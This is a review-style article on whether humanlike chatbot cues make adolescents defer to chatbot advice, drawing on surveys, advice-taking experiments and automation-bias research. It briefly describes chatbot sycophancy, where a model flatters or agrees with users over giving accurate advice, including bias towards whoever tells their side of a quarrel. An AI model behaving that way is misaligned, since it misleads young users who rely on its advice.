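# Humanlike chatbots and how far adolescents follow their advice

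## What deference to a chatbot is and how it is measured

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The ones most young people know, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, run on large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to reply fluently to almost anything a user types. Teenagers use them for homework, and also for questions they might otherwise take to a parent, a friend or a doctor. Many of these programs talk like a caring person. Researchers and lawmakers disagree about whether this makes adolescents more willing to follow a chatbot's advice, and about whether chatbots should talk differently in high-stakes contexts. A high-stakes context is a conversation in which following bad advice could cause serious or lasting harm, such as one about self-harm, medicine, drugs, abuse or large sums of money.

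### Who asks chatbots for advice

In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, published in JAMA Pediatrics, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of those who had, 42.8% sought such advice at least monthly, 63.3% had told nobody, and 91.7% called the advice somewhat or very helpful. RAND ran the survey, and in its announcement, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the researchers caution that this approval may reflect flattery more than the quality of the guidance. Such flattery is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

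Within the 12-to-21 age range, adults use chatbots in this way far more than schoolchildren do. After adjusting for sex, region and other characteristics, McBain and colleagues found that the odds of use were 3.65 times as high at ages 18 to 21 as at ages 12 to 14 (95% confidence interval 1.98 to 6.74). RAND's survey a year earlier showed a similar pattern. HealthDay (2025) reported 13.1% for the whole range and 22.2% for ages 18 to 21, which implies roughly 7% for ages 12 to 17 if there are about as many people at each year of age. Some of the rise from 13.1% to 19.2% may also come from the question's wording, since HealthDay's account of the earlier survey mentions feeling "sad, angry, or nervous" but not stress.

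McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, they report that 64% had used chatbots, 54% for help with schoolwork and 12% for emotional support or advice.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports much higher numbers for ages 9 to 17, from March 2026. Among children who used AI, 57% had sought information or advice about their health or body, 49% had sought advice on decisions about their future, and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems. Part of the gap with Pew arises because these percentages exclude the 14% of children who never use AI. Among all 1,204 children, the 37% becomes about 32%. The definition of AI probably matters more, because Common Sense Media counted writing assistants and AI summaries in search results as well as chatbots. A child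 who read an automatic summary about acne at the top of a search page could therefore be counted in the 57%.

Surveys of young adults should be kept separate from all of these. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that one in five Americans aged 18 to 29 said in February 2026 that they got emotional support from chatbots, but the survey included no minors.

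All these figures count asking. What a young person then does with the answer is a separate matter, and much harder to observe.

### Cues, anthropomorphism and deference

Humanlike cues are features that make a chatbot resemble a person, such as a name, first-person expressions of feeling, small talk or promises to be there. Designers can add or remove them. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) varied these cues in an online experiment with 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents. Each participant read two short transcripts in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. One chatbot had a relational style, expressing personal warmth and commitment: "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The other had a transparent style. It said that it was not human and that AI does not experience feelings, kept an informational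 tone, and referred to what many students go through in such situations. Both chatbots gave much the same advice, which was to tell the group how being ignored had felt.

Anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human traits to a machine. A designer can influence it but not control it. The adolescents in this experiment rated the relational chatbot 4.03 for humanlikeness on a five-point scale and the transparent one 3.30, so cues can raise anthropomorphism at this age. Cues do not account for all of it, because the transparent chatbot scored well above the bottom of the scale even though it had just disclaimed any feelings. Users bring some of the attribution with them, perhaps because they want company.

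Deference is adopting a source's answer or advice because that source gave it, without judging its merits. A pupil who copies a chatbot's solution to a maths problem without reading it is deferring, but one who follows the working, finds it sound and then corrects their own answer is not. Following wrong or harmful advice is overreliance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. Trust helps to produce reliance, but so do other things, such as wanting to save time. A teenager with an essay due in the morning may rely on a chatbot they hardly trust. People can also rely too much on a machine that has no name or personality. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, can arise with a plain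 warning light.

A humanlike cue may not lead an adolescent to anthropomorphize a chatbot, and an adolescent who does may still not defer to it. For example, one 13-year-old may enjoy a chatbot's small talk but still regard it as software. Another may feel that the chatbot cares about them but ignore its advice.

The kind of mind a user attributes to a chatbot also matters. According to research reviewed in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (2026), people perceive minds along two dimensions. Experience is the capacity to feel, for example, pain, fear or joy. Agency, which psychologists also call intelligence, is the capacity to reason, plan and know. Most people grant machines a fair amount of intelligence and almost no experience. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 American adults, with an average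 age of 47, rate ChatGPT's capacity for twenty mental states from 1 to 100. Ratings averaged 59 for states such as memory, planning and reasoning, and 12 for states such as happiness, guilt and hope.

Different cues prompt these two attributions. "I'm proud of you" hints at experience, while citations, tidy structure and a confident tone hint at intelligence. The attributions may also have different effects. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* reports experiments in which people played games for money with bots. In one game, players decided how much to give the bot; in the other, they handed money over in the hope of getting a share back. Players gave more generously to bots that seemed able to feel and placed more trust in bots that seemed able to think. Handing money to a bot differs from taking its advice about a friend, but the result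 is a reason to consider which kind of mind a humanlike chatbot's cues suggest.

### From rated trust to changed answers

Researchers most often measure rated trust, which is the average of people's answers when asked how much they trust a system. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adolescents rated their trust in the relational chatbot at 3.95 out of 5 and in the transparent one at 3.64. They were judging someone else's conversation with a chatbot about a problem that was not their own, and they received no advice to accept or refuse, so the ratings measure their impressions of the chatbots.

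Ratings of trust do not exactly track ratings of humanlikeness. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found, across more than 2,000 conversations between people and language models, that perceived warmth was associated with both higher trust and more anthropomorphism. Perceived competence was associated only with higher trust, so a chatbot can gain trust without seeming more like a person.

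Stated intention is a step closer to behavior. When Common Sense Media asked children whom they would go to first with a question about their health or body, 73% chose an adult and 12% chose an AI chatbot. Among children who used AI daily, 27% chose a chatbot. However, answering a survey has no consequences for the child, and a child who plans to ask a chatbot may not plan to follow its advice.

Researchers mostly measure advice-taking behaviour with the judge-advisor set-up, in which a participant answers a question, receives advice, and then answers again. The change between the two answers is the measure of advice-taking. Without the first answer, an experimenter would credit the adviser with every answer the participant had already reached alone.

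When participants choose between fixed options, the natural measure of deference is how often they switch their answer after the adviser disagrees. In Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. They chose an answer, saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen, and could then change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants' answers, which let the experimenters control its accuracy. Adviser and participant disagreed on 38.6% of the questions, and participants switched on 58.3% of those, or about nine switches each. Switching barely changed their accuracy, which went from 62.7% to 63.1%, because the advice was right only about as often as they were.

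The same experiment shows why trust ratings shouldn't be used in place of measures of behaviour. People who trusted ChatGPT's advice on the task more also followed it more, with a correlation of 0.58. People who thought ChatGPT might be conscious reported more trust in its advice generally, but switched slightly less often. General trust ratings alone would have suggested that these people were more likely to follow its advice on the task.

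Where answers are numbers, a finer measure is available, the adjustment score:

s = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first guesses 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 50. They have moved 10 of the 20 points toward the advice, so s = 0.5. Staying at 40 gives 0, and copying the advice gives 1. A final answer of 65 overshoots the advice and gives 1.25, while 35 moves away from it and gives −0.25. The score is undefined when the advice equals the first guess, because the distance between them is zero.

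This version of the score comes from work with adolescents whose advisers were people. In *Social information use in adolescents*, Molleman, Kanngiesser and van den Bos (2019) showed pupils aged 11 to 15 in Pune, India, a picture of 50 to 60 animals for six seconds, too briefly to count them. The pupils entered an estimate, saw one from an unknown adult or an unknown student of about their own age, and then entered a second estimate. They did this five times with each kind of adviser, and accurate estimates earned them extra pencils and notebooks. On average, they moved 47.5% of the way towards an adult's estimate and 43.7% of the way towards a peer's. These averages exclude the few cases in which a pupil moved away from the advice (2.2%) or past it (5.6%), but the main results held when the researchers included them.

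Very different habits can produce the same average. A pupil who always moves halfway towards the advice scores 0.5, and so does a pupil who copies the adviser half the time and ignores them the other half. The second pattern looks more like deference, and Molleman and colleagues found outright copying surprisingly common. In both experiments, the advice was a bare answer with no reasons, so participants could judge it only by its source and their own impression. Chatbots give reasons, so when a teenager changes their mind after three paragraphs of explanation, the change might be deference or persuasion. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to keep the advice identical and vary only who or what seems to be giving it.

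The Pune pupils and the American adults also show that people can take a lot of advice without it being wise to do so. The pupils moved their estimates nearly halfway towards the advice and became more accurate, largely because the researchers had chosen advice that usually pointed towards the truth. The adults switched their answers in more than half of the cases where they disagreed with their adviser, but their accuracy did not change. Selective trust, which means preferring a source that has been accurate to one that has been wrong, could hardly have helped them, since each had only one adviser and little means of checking it.

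### Following more and choosing worse

Using advice well requires discrimination, the ability to follow good advice and reject bad advice. It differs from a general tendency to follow more or less advice, whatever its quality. Ibrahim and colleagues describe studies that measure how often people follow good advice separately from how often they follow bad advice.

An invented example illustrates the difference. Suppose a chatbot gives a teenager 100 pieces of advice, 80 good and 20 bad. The table shows how much of the advice the teenager follows from a plain chatbot and from two imaginary humanlike versions of it.

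| Invented chatbot | Good advice followed (of 80) | Bad advice followed (of 20) | All advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56 (70%) | 8 (40%) | 64 | 0.78 |
| Humanlike A | 68 (85%) | 12 (60%) | 80 | 0.78 |
| Humanlike B | 56 (70%) | 12 (60%) | 68 | 0.27 |

The last column, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is a standard measure of how well someone can tell two things apart, in this case good and bad advice. It is based on a model in which each piece of advice seems more or less sound to the teenager, who follows any that seems sound enough. Good advice seems sounder on average, but impressions vary, so some bad advice seems sounder than some good advice. d′ is the distance between the two averages, in units of the spread within each group. A d′ of zero means the teenager cannot tell good advice from bad, and a larger d′ means the groups overlap less. To calculate it, one converts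 each percentage into a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 40% becomes −0.25) and subtracts the figure for bad advice from the figure for good. For the plain chatbot that is 0.52 + 0.25, which gives 0.78 when calculated from the unrounded figures.

With version A, the teenager needs less convincing to follow advice. They follow more of both the good and the bad, but can tell the two apart as well as they could with the plain chatbot. With version B, they follow more bad advice than they did with the plain chatbot but no more good advice, and d′ falls by about two thirds.

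The teenager follows 12 bad pieces of advice with either version, but with A they also benefit from 12 more good ones. Someone who recorded only the total would mistakenly think A more dangerous, because the teenager follows 80 pieces of advice with A and 68 with the other version. Both versions might well get the same higher score on a trust questionnaire, so a finding that humanlike cues raise trust does not show whether they raise harm.

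Version A can still be unsafe even though discrimination is unchanged. Compared with the plain chatbot, it leads the teenager to follow 12 more good pieces of advice and 4 more bad ones. This is a net benefit only if a bad piece does less than three times as much harm as a good piece does good. That is probably true of tips on revising for a test, but it plainly might not be true of advice about doses of medicine. The break-even point also depends on the chatbot's accuracy. It would rise from three to about fourteen if only 5 pieces in 100 were bad and the teenager followed the same percentages of good and bad advice. Version B has no break-even point because it adds harm without adding any benefit.

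Such calculations rarely work for real conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people use chatbots over many turns, often without forming a first answer of their own, and may adopt only part of a reply. Advice on relationships or distress may also have no agreed right answer. The student in the transcripts by Kim and colleagues, for example, decides to speak to the group, and no formula can turn that decision into an adjustment score. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest planting known errors in controlled studies and following people for days or weeks to see how things turn out. Both are harder than handing out a questionnaire, especially when the participants are minors and the errors concern their health.

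There are three competing views of how humanlike cues affect these rates. The first is that the cues lead young people to see a chatbot as someone who cares about them, so they follow its advice, even when it is bad. The second is that young people defer to a chatbot because it seems to know the answer, and a friendly voice adds little. The third is that a warm manner gets young people to ask for help and act on good advice, so removing it could do them more harm than good.

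## The case that humanlike cues make young people defer

According to the first view, humanlike cues lead young people to respond to a chatbot as they would to another person. They come to trust it and feel close to it, and people tend to follow advice from those they trust and feel close to. Adolescents are more susceptible than adults at each step because they are more sensitive to how others respond to them and have less practice judging advice.

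The argument applies whether or not the advice is good. If a chatbot has told a 14-year-old every evening for a month that it is on their side, they may accept its suggestion about a quarrel with a friend and later, for the same reason, its suggestion to stop taking their medication. The chatbot's warmth is not evidence that either suggestion is sound. If the argument is right, humanlike cues make young people follow more advice of every kind, including bad advice. The evidence is much better for the argument's early steps than for its last one.

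### Social responses to machines

In the 1990s Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and their colleagues ran many experiments on how people treat computers. They concluded that computers are social actors, meaning that people apply social rules to them without thinking. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises the main results: people were polite to polite computers, applied gender stereotypes to computers with gender cues, and favoured a computer on their own team, even while denying that computers deserved such treatment. According to *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, people also preferred computers that flattered them and cooperated more with one that shared their team's colour. Of these results, cooperation is the closest to following advice.

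The best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A desktop computer presented Stanford undergraduates with 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test and then praised its own teaching. The students rated the computer's performance on the same machine, on an identical machine in another room, or on paper. *Mobile Health Interventions* reports that they gave the kindest ratings on the same machine and later denied having been polite to it. The average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other one. The experimenters deliberately left out humanlike cues, so the computer had no face or voice and called itself "this computer" instead of "I".

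*Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) explains that Nass and Moon later put such behaviour down to habit. People have practised the rules of politeness so often that, once something triggers the routine, they stop looking for signs that it does not apply. Nass and his colleagues distinguished this automatic response from anthropomorphism, which they regarded as conscious belief. A chatbot's reminder that it is not human should help if social responses rest on such a belief, but if they are automatic, a teenager could accept the reminder and still feel rude ignoring the chatbot's advice.

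The politeness result has since failed to replicate. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants, compared with 20 in the original comparison. Their average age was 23. The average score was 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar suggests that the original effect came from novelty, since a computer with any social behaviour was unusual in the early 1990s, and predicts that chatbots will lose their social effect as they become ordinary. In one study that Heyselaar cites, people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and found it less likeable and less intimate with each conversation. Another possible explanation Heyselaar gives is that people used to cloud services may have assumed that the two computers shared their answers, and so been polite to both.

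Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, argue that the core idea still holds, though it may have limits for desktop computers. They rely mostly on other people's research, but in their own experiments, with 395 participants, the personality they gave a conversational agent affected how socially present it seemed. Their position is reasonable, because experiments with a computer that avoids the word "I" are weak evidence about a chatbot that says it is proud of you. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 study of brand chatbots, is a closer test. A conversational, human-sounding voice again made the chatbot seem more socially present, though the effects were generally smaller than in the original.

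The argument about adolescents depends only on the claim that humanlike cues bring out social responses. That claim has held up better than the broader one that people treat every interactive machine as a social partner, which is probably no longer true, if it ever was.

### Who sees a person in a chatbot

In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo set out a theory of when people anthropomorphize. It has three factors:

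- **Elicited agent knowledge** is what a person already knows about people, and how readily it comes to mind and seems to fit the thing in front of them.
- **Effectance motivation** is the wish to understand and predict how something will behave.
- **Sociality motivation** is the desire for company.

All of these plausibly apply to a teenager using a chatbot. When a chatbot talks about its feelings in the first person, it brings to mind what the teenager knows about people. Even slight humanlike cues can have this effect, according to Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*. Few teenagers know how a language model chooses its words, so "it likes me" is an easier explanation for a friendly reply than a statistical one. A lonely teenager also has a reason to want the chatbot to be a person.

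Social compensation is the idea that people who lack company look for substitutes. Epley and colleagues tested it in three studies, reported in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008). People who were chronically lonely, or whom the researchers had made to feel lonely, tended to see more human qualities in gadgets and animals or to believe more strongly in religious agents such as God. Jennifer Bartz and colleagues later found that reminding people of someone close to them reduced the anthropomorphism that goes with feeling disconnected, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to "Reconnect" Through Anthropomorphism*.

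The link with chronic loneliness now looks doubtful. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) tested it again in a registered report, a study whose plan reviewers accept before the researchers collect data. They found no reliable evidence that lonelier people anthropomorphize more. Chambers (2024), in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, calls this broadly a non-replication of the 2008 work, though the new study did not repeat the attempts to make people feel lonely. A reviewer noticed that anthropomorphism scores were low, and the participants were judging the same gadgets as in 2008. Those gadgets give a lonely person little to respond to, whereas a chatbot replies at once with questions about their day. The failed replication therefore weakens the general theory more than the case about chatbots, which needs its own evidence.

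### From closeness to compliance

There are good reasons to expect trust and closeness to make people more compliant. Someone who thinks an adviser cares about them will not expect to be misled, and may not bother to check the advice. Rejecting a friend's advice can also feel like a slight, and if people are polite to machines, they may be reluctant to reject a chatbot's advice too. A teenager who feels close to a chatbot will probably also bring it more problems, which gives it more chances to give bad advice.

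Some findings count against the simple account in which humanlike cues make people feel close to a chatbot, and so trust it and follow its advice. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) ran two randomised studies with 492 adults, who received replies from either a person or a language model in a written exchange designed to make strangers feel close quickly. In emotional exchanges, the model's replies produced more closeness than the human ones, but only when the researchers labelled them as human. A teenager who opens ChatGPT knows that no human is replying, so the same words may create less closeness. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that adults who watched a video presenting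 language models as companions attributed more mind to them, yet trusted their output less than adults who watched one presenting them as tools (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7).

*Automated social presence in artificial agents* (Juquelier, Hazée and colleagues, 2026) pooled 165 studies with 54,917 participants on agents that make users feel they are dealing with a social being, and describes the findings to date as mixed. Most studies that measure whether people follow a humanlike machine's advice have used adults.

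### Why adolescents might be more exposed

Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, makes the fullest case about adolescents, drawing on developmental research and consultations with experts, companies and young people. The brain systems that respond to reward and emotion tend to mature before those that support planning and weighing risks. Adolescents can therefore reason well about a neutral problem but are more likely to take risks when they feel strong emotions or other people are reacting to them. They are also turning from their parents towards their peers, which makes social feedback matter more to them.

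Neugnot-Cerioli argues that adolescents learn from friction in ordinary friendships, because a friend who disagrees or takes offence forces them to revise their assumptions. A chatbot that is always available and agreeable does not provide this friction. Companies may also have a commercial reason to make chatbots warmer, since warmth can bring users back more often. In a British survey by Internet Matters, which Neugnot-Cerioli cites, 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend. The figure was 50% among children with special educational needs or a health condition requiring professional help.

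This is a reason to expect a larger effect in adolescents, but none of these studies compared how adolescents and adults respond to the same chatbot's advice. Much of the developmental research concerns other teenagers, whose opinions can affect where someone sits at lunch. A chatbot's opinions have no such consequences, so an adolescent who cares intensely about what classmates think might not care at all about any opinion ChatGPT expresses.

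Some adolescents also dislike humanlike framing. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), a study of Chinese middle-school students, one interviewee objected that even the phrase "tries its best" made a chatbot sound too human. Another showed no sign of friendship with a chatbot but would still defer to it, believing it over their own answer to a multiple-choice question.

### What American adolescents preferred

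The most direct evidence about adolescents comes from the experiment by Kim and colleagues with the two transcripts about a group project. The researchers had GPT-4.5 write both, one with a relational chatbot that acts as a "best friend" and the other with a transparent chatbot, a caring assistant that is open about having no emotions. The transcripts were 175 and 179 words long, and participants read them in random order. The relational transcript ends with "I've got your back no matter what happens." The transparent one gives a reason for its advice: "Research shows clearly sharing feelings can help improve teamwork."

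The adolescents gave the relational chatbot higher average ratings on every measure:

| Adolescents' rating (1 to 5) | Relational | Transparent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Humanlikeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

When asked which chatbot they would talk to in real life, 66.8% of adolescents chose the relational one, 13.8% chose the transparent one, and 19.4% thought both were equally good. A smaller majority of parents, 53.4%, preferred the relational chatbot for their child, while 28.8% preferred the transparent one.

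These percentages leave out 31 adolescents who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot. Including them lowers the share who preferred the relational chatbot to about 60%. The questionnaire's labels may also explain part of the gap between parents and adolescents. Parents chose between a "friendly 'best-friend' chatbot" and an "honest 'helper' chatbot", while their children saw only "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B". The word "honest" might well have swayed undecided parents.

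Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer family relationships, according to their parents, and reported more anxiety and stress than those who preferred the transparent one. On the questionnaires' scale, 50 is the average for a reference population and 10 points is one standard deviation. For family relationships, the relational group averaged 46.6 and the transparent group 51.9. For anxiety, the averages were 51.3 and 44.9.

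Kim and colleagues interpret this as social compensation. However, adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot were only about as anxious as the reference population. The group that preferred the transparent chatbot was unusual in being much calmer than average, and it contained only about 35 adolescents. If social compensation explained the preference, the groups should have differed most clearly in social isolation, the measure closest to loneliness. But the overall result for isolation was borderline (p = 0.050), and no two groups differed reliably. The experiment does suggest that a warm chatbot appeals more to adolescents who are having a harder time than to those who are doing very well, but it cannot show that loneliness causes the preference.

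### How far the experiment supports the argument

In the experiment, humanlike cues made a chatbot seem more human to adolescents and made them feel closer to it, which supports the early steps of the argument. Novelty probably doesn't explain these effects, because 56% of the adolescents used ChatGPT at least a few times a week and 58% had tried a companion app.

The two chatbots differed in several cues at once, so it is harder to say which ones mattered. The transparent chatbot's appeal to "research" is also a cue to intelligence, which could have raised trust in it and hidden part of the effect of warmth. The student also says different things in the two conversations. The researchers' measure of humanlikeness has a similar problem, because one of its five items is about how clearly the chatbot communicates, which a machine can do without seeming human.

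The result for trust is the least secure. It rests on a single item, running from "I cannot trust" to "I can trust". Kim and colleagues list humanlikeness, likeability and closeness, but not trust, among the effects that survived further statistical adjustments. Their supplementary results show that the effect on trust lost significance when they adjusted for how often adolescents used ChatGPT, whether they had used any AI, or whether they had an autism diagnosis. It remained significant when they adjusted for use of companion apps and for diagnoses of depression or anxiety.

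Kim and colleagues describe the two styles as similarly helpful because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). But the raw difference was 0.41, larger than the 0.31 difference in trust, which was significant (p = 0.015). In a supplementary model that adjusted for any mental health diagnosis, both effects were significant, and the effect on helpfulness was larger.

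The cause may be technical. Each main test adjusted for some mix of age, gender and parents' education. Unless researchers first re-centre a variable such as age, this kind of model can end up testing the effect of style at a value of zero, which for age means a newborn. It can then miss a gap that is obvious in the averages.

On the simplest reading, adolescents found the relational chatbot both more trustworthy and more helpful. That reading undercuts the researchers' suggestion that relational language mainly changes how adolescents feel about a chatbot, not how useful they think it is. Perhaps they trusted it more partly because it seemed more useful, in which case friendship would only partly explain their trust.

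The experiment also does not establish that adolescents are especially susceptible. Parents rated the chatbots too, but Kim and colleagues analysed only the adolescents' ratings, so they did not test whether the relational style raises trust more in adolescents than in their parents. Younger adolescents trusted the relational chatbot slightly more than older ones did, but the correlation between age and trust was only −0.147, which means age accounts for about 2% of the variance in trust. Age was unrelated to how human the chatbot seemed.

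The study did not measure the last step, from trust to compliance, because participants received no advice of their own to follow or refuse. The trust ratings allow only a rough estimate of the effect on compliance. The 0.31-point gap in trust is about 0.28 standard deviations. In the experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, adults' trust in ChatGPT's advice on the task correlated at 0.58 with how much they followed it. If that link were entirely causal and applied equally to adolescents, the relational style would raise advice-taking by 0.28 × 0.58, or about 0.16 standard deviations, which would move an average adolescent from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

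Assuming that the whole correlation is causal probably overstates the effect. Even an effect of that size would be modest for any one teenager, though it could matter across millions of users. The calculation also leaves out closeness, where the gap was about 0.6 standard deviations. Months of real conversation might widen both gaps, or the novelty might wear off, as Heyselaar predicts. A pair of transcripts that takes a few minutes to read can't show which would happen.

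## The case that perceived competence drives deference

On the second view, young people follow a chatbot because it seems to know the answer. It replies within seconds on any subject and appears to have no stake in the matter, and accepting its reply is easier than working out an answer. A 15-year-old may copy ChatGPT's solution to a chemistry question without ever wondering whether the program cares about them.

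Ibrahim and colleagues describe models in which people decide whether to rely on a machine by weighing how likely it is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. Adolescents know less than adults about most subjects, so a chatbot's answer should often seem more likely to be right than their own. Warmth is not directly part of this judgment, so a colder tone might leave deference unchanged, or even raise it if it made the chatbot sound more expert or impartial. The evidence for this view comes almost entirely from adults, and much of it predates today's chatbots. But a good deal of it measures what people did, while most of the evidence for the first view does not.

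### Automation bias

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues did much of the early work on automation bias in the 1990s, using simulated flights. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map or when its gauges entered the red. Half also had an on-screen monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid was sometimes wrong but the map and gauges never were.

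People can make two kinds of error with such an aid. In an error of omission, they miss a problem because the aid didn't point it out. For example, a teenager might ask a chatbot about a painkiller, get an answer that doesn't mention the danger of combining it with alcohol, and go drinking that evening. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a teenager takes a chatbot's recommended dose even though it is higher than the one printed on the packet.

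The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, missed six and gave wrong instructions on six. The table shows how many events the average student in each group got right.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with wrong instructions from the aid | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

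The aid gave wrong instructions on six events. Judging by their total score, the students without the aid got full marks on those events. The students with the aid followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although accurate gauges were on the same screen. The aided group still scored higher overall, but its average of 88.7 was only 0.7 above what a student would have scored by following the aid every time and never looking at the gauges.

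With the aid, users gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the others. It would do more harm than good if each error it caused were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as each error it prevented.

The aid had no personality, so deference does not require one. Perceived competence explains some of the errors. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and of commission (0.59). However, students guessed on average that only about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94% were. Errors of commission correlated most strongly with saying that the aid let them off-load responsibility (0.66). The students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been making excuses.

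In a second experiment, with 144 students, neither a co-pilot nor the word "Verify" beside every instruction reduced errors. Teaching students about both kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no reliable effect on omissions. A chatbot's standing notice that it can make mistakes is more like the word "Verify" than like that training.

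Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that people become complacent about a machine when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with it for their attention, as the joystick did for Skitka's students. A teenager rushing through homework may be in a similar position. The explanation fits less well when a teenager asks a chatbot a single question late at night and reads the reply three times. The problem then may be that the teenager has no gauge to check the reply against, for example when the question is whether a friend is really angry.

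### Algorithm appreciation and aversion

Skitka's first experiment did not test whether students would have obeyed a person just as readily. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, compared human and machine sources of advice by giving everyone the same advice under different labels. They asked 202 adults to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed them an estimate of 163 pounds. Some participants read that this was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from people's guesses. Both descriptions were true, and the man weighed 164 pounds.

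Participants moved 45% of the way towards the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. The difference also appeared when adults forecast the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and when they guessed how attractive, funny and enjoyable one stranger would find another (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict this last result, and the researchers, on average, expected the opposite.

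Since the advice was identical, the difference in how much people followed it under each label is a fairly pure measure of deference. The deference may have been sensible, because participants who were more comfortable with numbers relied more on the algorithm's estimate. The advice in the weight experiment was also nearly perfect, so following it improved people's guesses. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether they would have rejected bad advice from the same source.

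Logg and colleagues compared the algorithm with anonymous strangers, so their results do not show that people prefer an algorithm to an adviser who seems to care about them, which is the comparison that matters most for a warm chatbot. The preference for the algorithm also weakened when people could choose their own estimate instead. Professionals with forecasting experience relied on the algorithm less than other people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

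People may give an algorithm more weight because of the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which they assume that machines perform better than people. In 2008, S. Shyam Sundar described a version for news, in which readers assume that a machine that chose a story must be "objective in its selection and free from ideological bias" (quoted in Waddell, 2025). In *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) later developed a questionnaire to measure the heuristic. Participants' labels for machines included "expert", "efficient" and "fair", but also "rigid" and "superfluous".

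A teenager who applies this shortcut to a chatbot might ask it to settle a quarrel because, unlike their friends, it seems neutral. But the chatbot usually has only one account of the quarrel, and sycophancy may bias it towards whoever gave it.

High expectations of machines can also lead to disappointment. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. They then often chose the human, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had not seen the algorithm perform chose it more often than they chose a human, although many later writers took the study as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms.

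People who defer to a machine because it seems competent may stop when it fails, but only if they notice the failure. A pupil whose maths answer is marked wrong will notice, but a teenager who took bad advice about a friendship may blame the friend instead of the chatbot. Humanlike cues might also prolong deference, since an earlier experiment that Colombatto and colleagues cite found that people were slower to lose trust in humanlike agents after an error.

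### Advice from language models

The machines in these older experiments produced warnings or numbers. A chatbot holds a conversation, so users can more easily attribute experience to it as well as intelligence. In the population quiz by Colombatto and colleagues, adults could switch their answers after seeing what they believed were ChatGPT's. The results show how each attribution relates to advice-taking.

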